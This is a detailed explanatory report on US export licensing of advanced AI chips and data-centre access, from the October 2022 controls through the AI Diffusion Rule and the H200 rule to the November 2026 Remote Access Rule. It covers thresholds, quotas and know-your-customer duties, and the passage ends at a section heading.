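# Licensing access to advanced AI chips in data centres

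## AI chips, data centres and export licences

AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run artificial intelligence models. The American firm Nvidia designs most of them, including the H100, H200 and B300. The largest models need many thousands of these chips working together. Owners install the chips in data centres, which the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) defines as physical facilities that house and run large computer systems. The computing power a data centre supplies is called "compute". Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful chips to China. Since 19 November 2026, under a new Remote Access Rule, licensing has also affected whom foreign data centres may serve.

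People's views on trade, alliances and state power partly determine whether they think a government should decide who may hold large stocks of AI chips. Whether licensing makes the country safer is a more factual question. It depends on how much computing power the licences keep from rivals, above all Chinese companies, and how much they slow data-centre building.

### One server, from designer to user

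The supply chain for a server with eight H100 chips, bound for a data centre in Malaysia, starts with Nvidia's designers in California. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts Nvidia's share of the design market for data-centre chips at over 90 per cent. A government therefore has very few firms to watch at the design stage, and it can close a foreign market to a product by setting a limit on performance.

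Nvidia sends the design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A packaging company then assembles and tests the chip. The US government has a second reason to care about these steps, because a Chinese company could design its own chip and order it from a foundry abroad. National Law Review (2026) lists this route beside renting and smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department office that issues the licences, therefore has foundries and packagers presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the controls unless they can overcome that presumption. In the newest version of this rule, much depends on whether the chip's designer holds "approved" or "authorized" status, according to Holland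 & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

A server maker puts the eight chips into one box and sells it, perhaps through a distributor. Officials can see much less at this stage, because there are resellers in many countries instead of a handful of manufacturers, and the information about a buyer is mainly what the seller declares. An official can hold up a suspicious shipment, but only after finding a reason to suspect it.

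A server becomes easier to find again once it is running among thousands of others. Sastry and colleagues put the power draw of an eight-chip Nvidia system at 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon announced needs more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Satellite pictures show most buildings of that kind, but an owner could put one underground. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Barath Harithas suggests that an aluminium smelter would hide the electricity use. Finding the building also does not undo the sale because, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out, nobody can call back a chip after export.

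The last two steps leave no trace outside the data centre. The owner may rent the server to a tenant, who trains or runs a model on it, and the tenant's customers may use that model from anywhere. The owner knows who the tenant is, but a government usually finds out only if the owner keeps records and hands them over. The government will mostly learn nothing about individual chatbot users, since each uses so little computing power.

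### Owning chips and using them

Renting AI chips is more common than owning them, as Sastry and colleagues observe, but it fits awkwardly into an export licensing system that developed around shipments.

Diversion occurs when chips go to a buyer or a country that the licence rules do not allow. A Malaysian firm that buys a server of AI chips and secretly sends it on to Shenzhen has diverted the chips. It is also diversion if the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company buys the server without a licence, even if the server stays in Malaysia. But if a Malaysian firm owns the server, keeps it in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer over a network, the chips have not moved to another buyer or country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's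 data centre without receiving any hardware, software or technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that a company providing computing capacity as a service fell outside the export regulations because it was not shipping anything. Chinese companies could therefore rent access abroad to chips they could not buy, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) names Southeast Asia among the places where they did so. The Remote Access Rule now covers large rentals, though WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given BIS the authority for the whole rule.

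### What a licence is

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for AI chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country. A sale between two Malaysian firms can therefore need a US licence.

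The foreign direct product rule lets the United States apply its law to chips made and sold abroad, such as one made by a Taiwanese factory and sold by a Singaporean reseller. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* gives the legal definition of a "direct product" as the immediate product of using some technology or software. If that technology or software is American, or if the factory relies on American equipment, BIS can treat the foreign-made article as falling under its regulations. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* stresses that the rule can apply even to an article that contains no American parts and never passes through the United States. Few advanced chips fall outside the rule, because chip designers and foundries all over the world use American design software and machinery.

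Companies have paid penalties for ignoring the foreign direct product rule. Robert Bosch, a German firm, shipped about $72 million worth of sensors and automotive software from abroad to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024. In June 2026 it agreed to a penalty of about $36 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *News and Updates* (2026). The goods were foreign-made, so BIS had jurisdiction over them only because of the rule.

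Whether an AI chip needs a licence depends on the buyer as well as the destination. The most important category of buyer is the covered company, which has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country in "Country Group D:5", the regulations' name for countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia and Iran, and China here includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. A covered company stays covered wherever it sets up, a point that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated in May, dating the requirement to November 2023.

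The Entity List names organisations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to send these organisations controlled goods, but an organisation can easily change its name. In September 2025 BIS extended the list automatically to any firm at least half owned by listed organisations, then suspended the extension. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because the Chinese subsidiary of a listed Chinese firm is a covered company anyway.

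When an export needs a licence, the chance of getting one depends partly on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a reason not to. This is close to a ban, although companies can still apply. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application on its facts, without presuming refusal. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions, for exports from the United States to buyers in China and Macau. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. A presumption of denial therefore has much of its effect by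 deterring applications, so a count of refused licences will understate that effect.

### Measuring the chips

A rule about powerful chips needs a measure of power. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP, which National Law Review defines as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the operation. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of two. Manufacturers usually count both already when they advertise operations per second, so the sum is short. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

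TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

The same chip performs half as many operations on 16-bit numbers and the product is the same, so the score does not depend on which speed the seller quotes.

For a group of chips BIS adds up the scores and calls the total aggregate TPP. Analysts more often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Dividing the TPP figures in National Law Review by 15,832 gives the conversion:

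| Hardware | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 246 |

In the table, the H200 has exactly the same TPP as the H100, though its larger and faster memory makes it better at many AI tasks. TPP ignores memory, and it is based on the manufacturer's peak figure, which no real workload sustains. BIS evidently knows this, because its January 2026 policy for China combines a ceiling of 21,000 TPP with a separate ceiling on memory bandwidth. H100-equivalents calculated from TPP have the same limitations and are best read as a rough common measure.

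### Why control chips

Sastry and colleagues gave an early and full argument that chips are a better target for government control than other inputs to AI, such as data, algorithms or skilled people. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they use a lot of land and electricity. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary, and while one party uses a chip's capacity nobody else can. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up their specifications. Very few firms make them or the machines used to produce them. Algorithms do worse on most of these criteria. Once somebody publishes one, anybody can easily copy it, and Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

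The argument is strongest for chips that their user owns. Renting weakens detectability most. An analyst can use satellite pictures to find a data centre in Malaysia and estimate its size from the power supply, but can't see who the tenants are or whether they are training a model or running a shop's website. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding this out would require monitoring and reporting by the data centre's owner, which raises privacy problems. Quantity is also harder to establish. The owner's meter records what each tenant uses, but no single meter shows the total if a tenant rents from several owners or goes through an intermediary.

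Renting chips improves excludability in one respect. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* argues against simply banning rentals, because a provider can see how much computing power a customer uses and can restrict or shut off access at any moment, whereas an exporter of chips gives up control for good. But the data centre's owner controls access, earns money from the tenant, and may be a foreign company with little interest in American policy. A government that wants to restrict access must therefore get the owner to check who the customers are and who owns them (know-your-customer checks), and then trust the results. The fourth property hardly changes, since rented chips come from the same few factories as any others, and the threat of losing future supplies is Washington's main leverage over such an owner.

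### What the licences are for

Officials have given several reasons for restricting chip exports, and these call for somewhat different controls. The military reason came first. According to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls*, the October 2022 rules rested on concern about Chinese weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms and human rights abuses. Two years later, the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), in the copy on FR Tracker, mentioned electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and mass surveillance. It is not obvious that these uses need enormous data centres. Sastry and colleagues give specialised military AI as an example of a danger that takes little compute and probably needs some other remedy.

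The risk of cyberattacks is a stronger reason to regulate large-scale compute. Sastry and colleagues describe models that understand computer systems well enough to design sophisticated viruses, and note that criminals or hostile states could steal such a model and run copies undetected. If copies are that hard to find, it makes more sense to intervene earlier, when a developer needs a great many chips to train the model.

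The third aim is to maintain the US lead in AI itself. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead in certain foundational technologies, including advanced chips, was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". According to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), American leadership in AI had become BIS's primary concern by 2023. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) uses the term "chip moat" for the underlying assumption that China cannot catch up at the frontier if America amasses the chips and controls where they go.

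Restricting a rival's access to chips slows its progress but does not stop it. Egan reports that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability about every eight months. At that pace, a model that takes 80,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years, and a rival that cannot get licences for 80,000 chips could probably still obtain 10,000. Egan replies that advancing the frontier still takes ever more computing power, so whoever has the most stays ahead. That is a fair reply if the goal is to stay ahead, but it is less reassuring if the concern is a particular dangerous capability, because other countries will still develop it later.

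It is also unclear which lead to measure. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million, but argued that China does not need parity, only enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the largest American training runs. Harithas thought China could already do this when those runs used about 100,000 chips, but could not once they required millions. The Chinese total excludes smuggled chips, which Harithas found too hard to quantify, and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad through intermediaries.

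## Licence rules from 2022 to mid-2026

The US government changed its rules on who may hold AI chips abroad several times between October 2022 and mid-2026. It began with a near-ban on sales to China, extended licensing to about 40 more countries and to Chinese companies everywhere, and then planned to ration chips across most of the world. A new administration dropped that plan and, eight months later, made it easier to sell chips to China.

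### October 2022: powerful chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the rules, required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached two thresholds. One was a processing score of 4,800, calculated in much the same way as today's TPP. The H100 scores more than three times that. The other was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Chips that train a large model together must keep passing results to each other, so a fast link is a fair sign that a chip belongs in a large cluster.

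Most applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS wrote new foreign direct product rules to cover chips made abroad. It also required a licence for certain items bound for a Chinese supercomputer. This is an end-use control, meaning that the licence requirement depends on what the goods will be used for.

The Chinese government has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which it tries to remove the barriers between civilian and military research. When BIS explained a related control on Americans who help Chinese chip factories, it argued that this policy makes it harder to tell which goods are meant for weapons. If officials can't separate military from civilian customers, the obvious alternative to restricting only military sales is to require licences for sales to the whole country, though this also affects many customers who have nothing to do with weapons.

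BIS put the rule into force without first asking for comments. Companies complained afterwards that they had no time to prepare, and one suggested delaying the start of such rules in future. BIS replied a year later that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines.

The new rule covered only chips that reached both thresholds, which was its weak point. A chip with the H100's full processing score needed no licence under the rule if its link to other chips ran at 500 gigabytes a second. A designer could make such a chip by slowing down a single component, and it would be just as fast on its own but somewhat worse in a big cluster.

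### October 2023: subsidiaries and third countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spent the following year studying how well the controls worked and concluded that chips below the thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. Its second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the link-speed criterion and introduced total processing performance (TPP). Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, whatever its link speed.

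That change alone would still have let buyers avoid the controls by replacing one large chip with several small ones. BIS therefore added a second test, performance density, which is roughly the TPP per square millimetre of chip. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also came under the strictest control if its density was at least 5.92. If a designer cut a chip with a TPP of 4,800 into three equal pieces, each would score 1,600, below the main threshold, but its density would be unchanged because it would also have a third of the area. Some weaker chips went into a lower tier, where an exporter to China had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needed a licence. Chips for gaming and other consumer uses stayed outside the rule if their TPP was below 4,800.

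BIS also cited press and other public reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using and operating data centres outside China. It responded with the headquarters test that defines a covered company. The test took effect on 17 November 2023, with a presumption of denial for licence applications.

BIS also required licences for exports to about 40 countries beyond China, according to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Updates October 2022 Semiconductor Export Control Rules* (2023). Some of these countries are under US arms embargoes, and their buyers also faced a presumption of denial. Officials would presume approval for the others, which were on older US lists because of concerns about national security or missile technology. Licensing in this second group served mainly as a reporting system. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced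 Computing Semiconductors* (2023) explains that it gives officials a better view of where chips go.

The 43 public comments on the 2022 rule included a warning that firms without specialist lawyers would "over-comply", turning away lawful business because they could not be sure it was allowed. The Bureau of Industry and Security denied that only a handful of experts could understand its rules, but it simplified the calculations.

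The headquarters test did not cover rentals. BIS only asked cloud companies and others for their views on possible regulations, including know-your-customer checks, and the Remote Access Rule came three years later.

### Vetting the data centre

The 2023 rule created a practical difficulty for ordinary data-centre builders in the newly licensed countries. They might expect approval but still needed licences for their shipments, and a large data centre takes many shipments. In October 2024 BIS offered an alternative called data centre validated end user status. BIS vets the operator once, after which suppliers can send it chips without a licence for each shipment. The bureau already had a similar programme for other goods going to China and India. According to the preamble in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS justified the new version partly by AI's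 potential benefits in fields such as healthcare and education.

BIS revised the conditions in January 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the revised text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The owner of the chips is the applicant, and if another company runs the data centre, that company needs its own authorisation. An applicant must have no ties, including joint research, to the military and intelligence bodies that US export rules restrict. It must report investors and lenders from China and other embargoed countries, except for tiny holdings in companies listed on allied stock exchanges. It must also show that it does not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from those countries, so an operator that relied on Huawei's AI chips could not qualify.

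Security conditions cover both the building and its computers. The data centre must meet standards based on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest general security level for commercial cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor must confirm this every year. The operator must also have a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and use hardware and software that detect tampering.

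After approval, the operator must send BIS an inventory of its chips every six months, with the dates it received them. It must also keep records for five years and let officials review them on site. An operator with authorisation for a single country also has to list its customers and explain how it can check that the chips are still there. The rule's example is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a secure server nearby. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response proves that the chip is close, but a slow one is inconclusive.

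Applying to the programme was voluntary, and a company that BIS turned down could still seek ordinary licences. The programme gave officials information they could not easily get from a reseller's declaration, but only about companies that thought the convenience was worth the effort of applying. These were unlikely to include firms that intended to divert chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

At the end of 2024, the rules still did not limit how many chips a friendly country could accumulate, and buyers in most of the world needed no licence unless they were covered companies. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, with exceptions and quotas that depended on the country. BIS had also become more worried about AI models themselves. The rule's preamble, in FR Tracker's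 copy, cites assessments by US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks.

The rule divided the world into three groups:

- **Allied countries.** These were the United States and 18 others: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Companies located and headquartered there could buy without a licence and without a numerical limit, after signing a certificate about how they would use the chips.
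- **Embargoed countries.** The group consisted of Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists by name. Officials would continue to presume denial.
- **Everyone else.** Most countries belonged here, including India, Brazil, Malaysia, Poland and Switzerland. Their buyers needed licences, and each country had a quota.

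The default quota for a country in the last group was 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. Officials would presume approval until licensed purchases reached the quota and refuse applications after that. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards the quota. A government could double its country's quota by signing an agreement with Washington. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these agreements as covering export controls, clean energy and technology security.

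The same default quota applied to India, with over a billion people, and to Iceland, with about 400,000. Because BIS set the quota in TPP, a country could import fewer units of a more powerful chip. A quota of 790 million TPP equals about 14,600 B300s, or 203 of Nvidia's GB300 racks. BIS planned to review the quotas every year but did not commit to figures beyond 2027.

Small buyers could import chips outside their country's quota. Anyone outside the embargoed countries, except a covered company, could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a licence. BIS counted all purchases by the same ultimate parent together, so a company could not multiply its allowance by buying through subsidiaries. But thirty unrelated buyers could together import slightly more in one year than their country's entire three-year quota. The allowance helped universities and hospitals, but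 a smuggler could also exploit it through thirty shell companies if BIS failed to find their common owner.

Large operators could escape the national quota by becoming validated end users. BIS split that status in two. A *national* validated end user could build in one named country, up to a limit that rose every quarter until 2027, and needed a separate authorisation for each further country. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the final limit as 320,000 advanced chips. The main limits for countries outside the allied and embargoed groups were:

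| Who receives the chips | Limit in TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer without a licence, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| All ordinary licensed buyers in a country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same buyers, if their government has an agreement | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One national validated end user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One national validated end user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
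| One national validated end user, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| One national validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that chips belonging to validated end users did not count against the country's quota. The 50,000-chip quota therefore capped only the companies there that BIS had not vetted, though people often described it as a cap on the whole country. A country with five national validated end users could have held 1.6 million H100s in 2027 on top of its quota. The US government would largely have decided whether a country could exceed its quota this way, because BIS chose whom to approve and the conditions for national status included an agreement between the two governments.

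A *universal* validated end user needed only one authorisation for data centres in many countries. Only companies headquartered in the allied group could apply. Each had to keep at least 75 per cent of its total computing power in allied countries, including the United States, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. BIS promised to decide complete applications within 30 days where appropriate, but wanted 180 days' notice before chips went to a data centre in a new location.

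### Where a cloud company could put 100,000 chips

An American cloud company with universal status that owned 100,000 H100s and no other chips would have to keep at least 50,000 in the United States. It could put another 25,000 in Germany and Japan, leaving 25,000 for countries outside the allied group. None of these countries could have more than 7,000, so the company would need at least four such countries. It might put 7,000 each in India, Brazil and Malaysia and the last 4,000 in Poland.

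The result is very different if the company wants 100,000 chips in Malaysia alone. These can make up at most 7 per cent of its total, so it would have to own the equivalent of

100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.43 million H100s.

That is roughly a tenth of the AI chips that Harithas projected for the United States at the end of 2025, and few companies could have owned so many. A smaller company would have done better with national status, which would have allowed it about 100,000 chips in Malaysia by the end of 2025. Without either status, it would have had to share Malaysia's quota with all other buyers. Even a doubled quota with no other buyers would have been slightly too small for 100,000 H100s.

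Unlike fixed quotas, percentages have the advantage of letting a company expand abroad as long as it also expands at home. They also favour the largest companies. A cloud company ten times the size could place 70,000 chips in Malaysia on the same terms, more than the default quota would allow all the country's ordinary licensed buyers combined.

### Limits on use

The AI Diffusion Rule also covered what companies did on the chips. BIS required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Validated end users needed permission to train such a model outside the allied countries, or for a customer headquartered outside them. They could still rent out chips for running models. BIS wrote that it would restrict this only if it put equivalent restrictions on data centres in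 the United States.

A Chinese developer could therefore have kept renting chips abroad for smaller training runs and for serving its users. BIS did warn cloud companies in general that if a customer from outside the allied group wanted to train a model with controlled weights, they should ask whether the customer planned to export the model. This was a first attempt to license computing power by its use, and it depended on the provider knowing what its customer was doing.

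### May 2025: withdrawal and guidance

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing in part that it burdened American companies and offended the many countries outside the allied group. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS said that it would formally rescind the rule and issue a replacement. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. For those eighteen months, the regulations still contained national quotas that officials had been told not to enforce, and the 2023 rules continued to determine who needed a licence.

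BIS published three pieces of guidance on the day of the announcement. One extended the government's concern beyond who held American chips to include who held Chinese ones. It warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking US export rules. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably made or obtained the chips in violation of those rules.

BIS also issued guidance on rentals, advising that a licence might be needed when a chip supplier knew that a cloud company would use its chips to train an AI model for a Chinese customer, and that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rentals remained legal. The guidance was also hard to apply, because chip suppliers seldom know who a data centre's tenants will be, let alone what their models are for.

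The last document listed warning signs of diversion that sellers should investigate before shipping, such as a data centre that could not show it had enough power and cooling for the chips it had ordered. Such guidance adds no licence requirement, but a company that ignores a published warning sign will find it harder to claim ignorance later. Compared with the AI Diffusion Rule, the document shifted much of the work of keeping chips from Chinese buyers back from officials to sellers.

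### January 2026: H200s for China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips and AMD its MI325X chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, argued in a press release that controlled sales would strengthen the American "technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). For three years officials had treated fewer American chips in China as a gain for US security, but they now saw some benefit in Chinese companies building on American technology.

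The rule limits case-by-case review to chips within 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, which includes the H200 and the MI325X but excludes the B200 and B300. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text in the Federal Register, an exporter must certify that certain conditions are met before officials will consider the application on its merits. The 25 per cent fee does not appear in that text.

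One condition limits the computing power that goes to China and Macau to 50 per cent of what customers in the United States have received of the same product since it went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, China and Macau could receive 500,000, or 7.9 billion TPP, which is ten times the default quota that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given India. The limit stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips. It also prevents the old workaround of designing a special chip for China, because a product with no American sales has no allowance.

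The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States for any of its advanced chips. An American company waiting for B300s could therefore have grounds to object to a shipment of H200s to China. The exporter must certify, too, that making chips for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. However, BIS allows for "normal lead times", which can be long when every chip is sold before it leaves the factory. BIS relies heavily on the exporter's own account of its supply, although it intends to check the certifications.

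Before every shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. Since TSMC makes most such chips in Taiwan, a server for Shanghai has to travel through the United States first. The test protects well against mislabelled hardware, but it does not track what happens to the chips after they arrive.

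A Chinese recipient of the chips must describe its physical security and know-your-customer checks, and neither the recipient nor anyone with remote access may be a military or military-intelligence user. If the recipient plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Models trained on the chips may not go to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. BIS had said in 2022 that civilian and military customers in China are hard to tell apart, and with these conditions it relied on Chinese data centres to separate them. The section on licensing decisions covers how officials have handled the applications.

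Officials still presumed denial if a Chinese company wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, though the same company could get case-by-case review for a data centre in Shanghai. An exporter sending H200s to Shanghai also had to name the intended remote users in advance, while a foreign-owned data centre in a country without a licence requirement could rent much more powerful B300s to a Chinese developer without submitting such a list.

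## What the November 2026 rule requires

The Remote Access Rule introduced a licence requirement for large rentals of advanced AI chips to Chinese developers. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which binds companies while the agency collects comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

The November 2026 rule, published as BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains a worldwide licence requirement that depends on whom a data centre serves, and a separate requirement for chips going to five countries. It covers the same chips as before, but refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" because of a recent executive order. A BIS press release (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign that the government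 was split over whether to issue the rule.

### The 12 million threshold

A company needs a licence to send AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The requirement also applies to sales within a foreign country and to related software and technology. BIS reviews applications case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters cannot use any standing licence exceptions unless BIS provides otherwise.

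National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that it takes 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s to cross the threshold. Three of Nvidia's GB300 racks fall just below it, and a fourth exceeds it. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, whereas the guidance of May 2025 had directed sellers' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts. The threshold is also less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import each year without a licence, though that allowance counted purchases rather than access, which the new threshold counts.

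TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer uses them. A Chinese firm that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about ten times as much computing as one that rents 800 for a month, but only the shorter rental exceeds the threshold.

It is less clear whether BIS will add together the access of several Chinese tenants in one building. The rule's introduction refers to access for "an entity", in the singular, while WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at the data centre. On the second reading, two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H100s each would together cross the threshold, so a cautious operator will count their chips together.

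BIS adds up a tenant's access across "linked data centres", so that an operator cannot stay under the limit by putting 700 chips for the same tenant in each of several linked buildings. Morrison Foerster describe linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. The link can be purely digital. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve covered companies from the rest. Under this definition, a Chinese developer could apparently still rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, as long as the sites did not work as one. This arrangement would be poor for training a large model, because the chips need to exchange results quickly, but it could work well for answering chatbot users.

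BIS also counts indirect access. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the control covers a data centre whose customer has no Chinese owner but trains AI models for a covered company, helps to train them, or supplies them to one. The rule clearly applies, for example, when a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a firm in Shenzhen. Read literally, the wording might also apply when a Japanese software company trains a model for its own purposes and later licenses it to a bank in Shanghai.

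### What the seller has to find out

The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, which under the export regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks and to be able to hand it over, which makes it difficult for the seller to protect itself by asking few questions, as it normally could under such a rule. The checks must establish whether anyone in China, Macau or another embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

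If the data centre's operator refuses to answer, or cannot, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller can still resolve the doubt before shipping, perhaps by getting the information another way. Otherwise it must apply for a licence or drop the sale. Without this presumption, an operator with many Chinese tenants could protect its supplier by keeping quiet. But the presumption also applies when an operator has honest reasons for refusing, such as a confidentiality clause. It does little against an operator that hands over false records, because the seller then has an answer on file.

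Law firms disagree about which customers the rule covers. Most apply the usual headquarters test. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also includes companies owned or controlled by people or firms in those places. Holland & Knight thinks BIS reads "ultimate parent" broadly, considering control as well as ownership. The difference matters to a start-up that has moved its headquarters to Singapore but whose controlling shareholder still lives in Shanghai.

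The rule still applies to chips built into another product. US export law often exempts foreign products whose American parts make up only a small share of their value, but BIS does not allow that exemption here. BIS can also require a licence for particular shipments, by writing to the company or amending the regulations, when the risk of a prohibited use is too high.

### When the customers change

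If a data centre's chips change from a permitted to a prohibited use, its owner or operator needs a licence, whether or not it took part in the original import. This can happen when a data centre buys chips for local customers and takes on a Chinese tenant a year later. BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", its term for a handover of goods within a foreign country, even if the servers don't move. Sellers must warn their customers about this when they supply chips without a licence.

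Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. An application still pending on that date does not allow them to continue. The comment period closes less than a month before the deadline, so operators must apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule in response to comments.

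BIS does not define "significant volume" for these existing arrangements, although A&O Shearman think it reasonable to assume it means more than 12 million TPP. The penalty is vague too. Operators that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions", but WilmerHale point out that BIS does not identify the prohibition that a licence would lift. BIS seems to be threatening to cut off the operator's supply of new chips, which would give it much less influence over a company that is content with the chips it has than over one that plans to expand.

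Chips already in transit when BIS published the rule can travel under the old rules if they arrive within 30 days.

### The exemption for recommender systems

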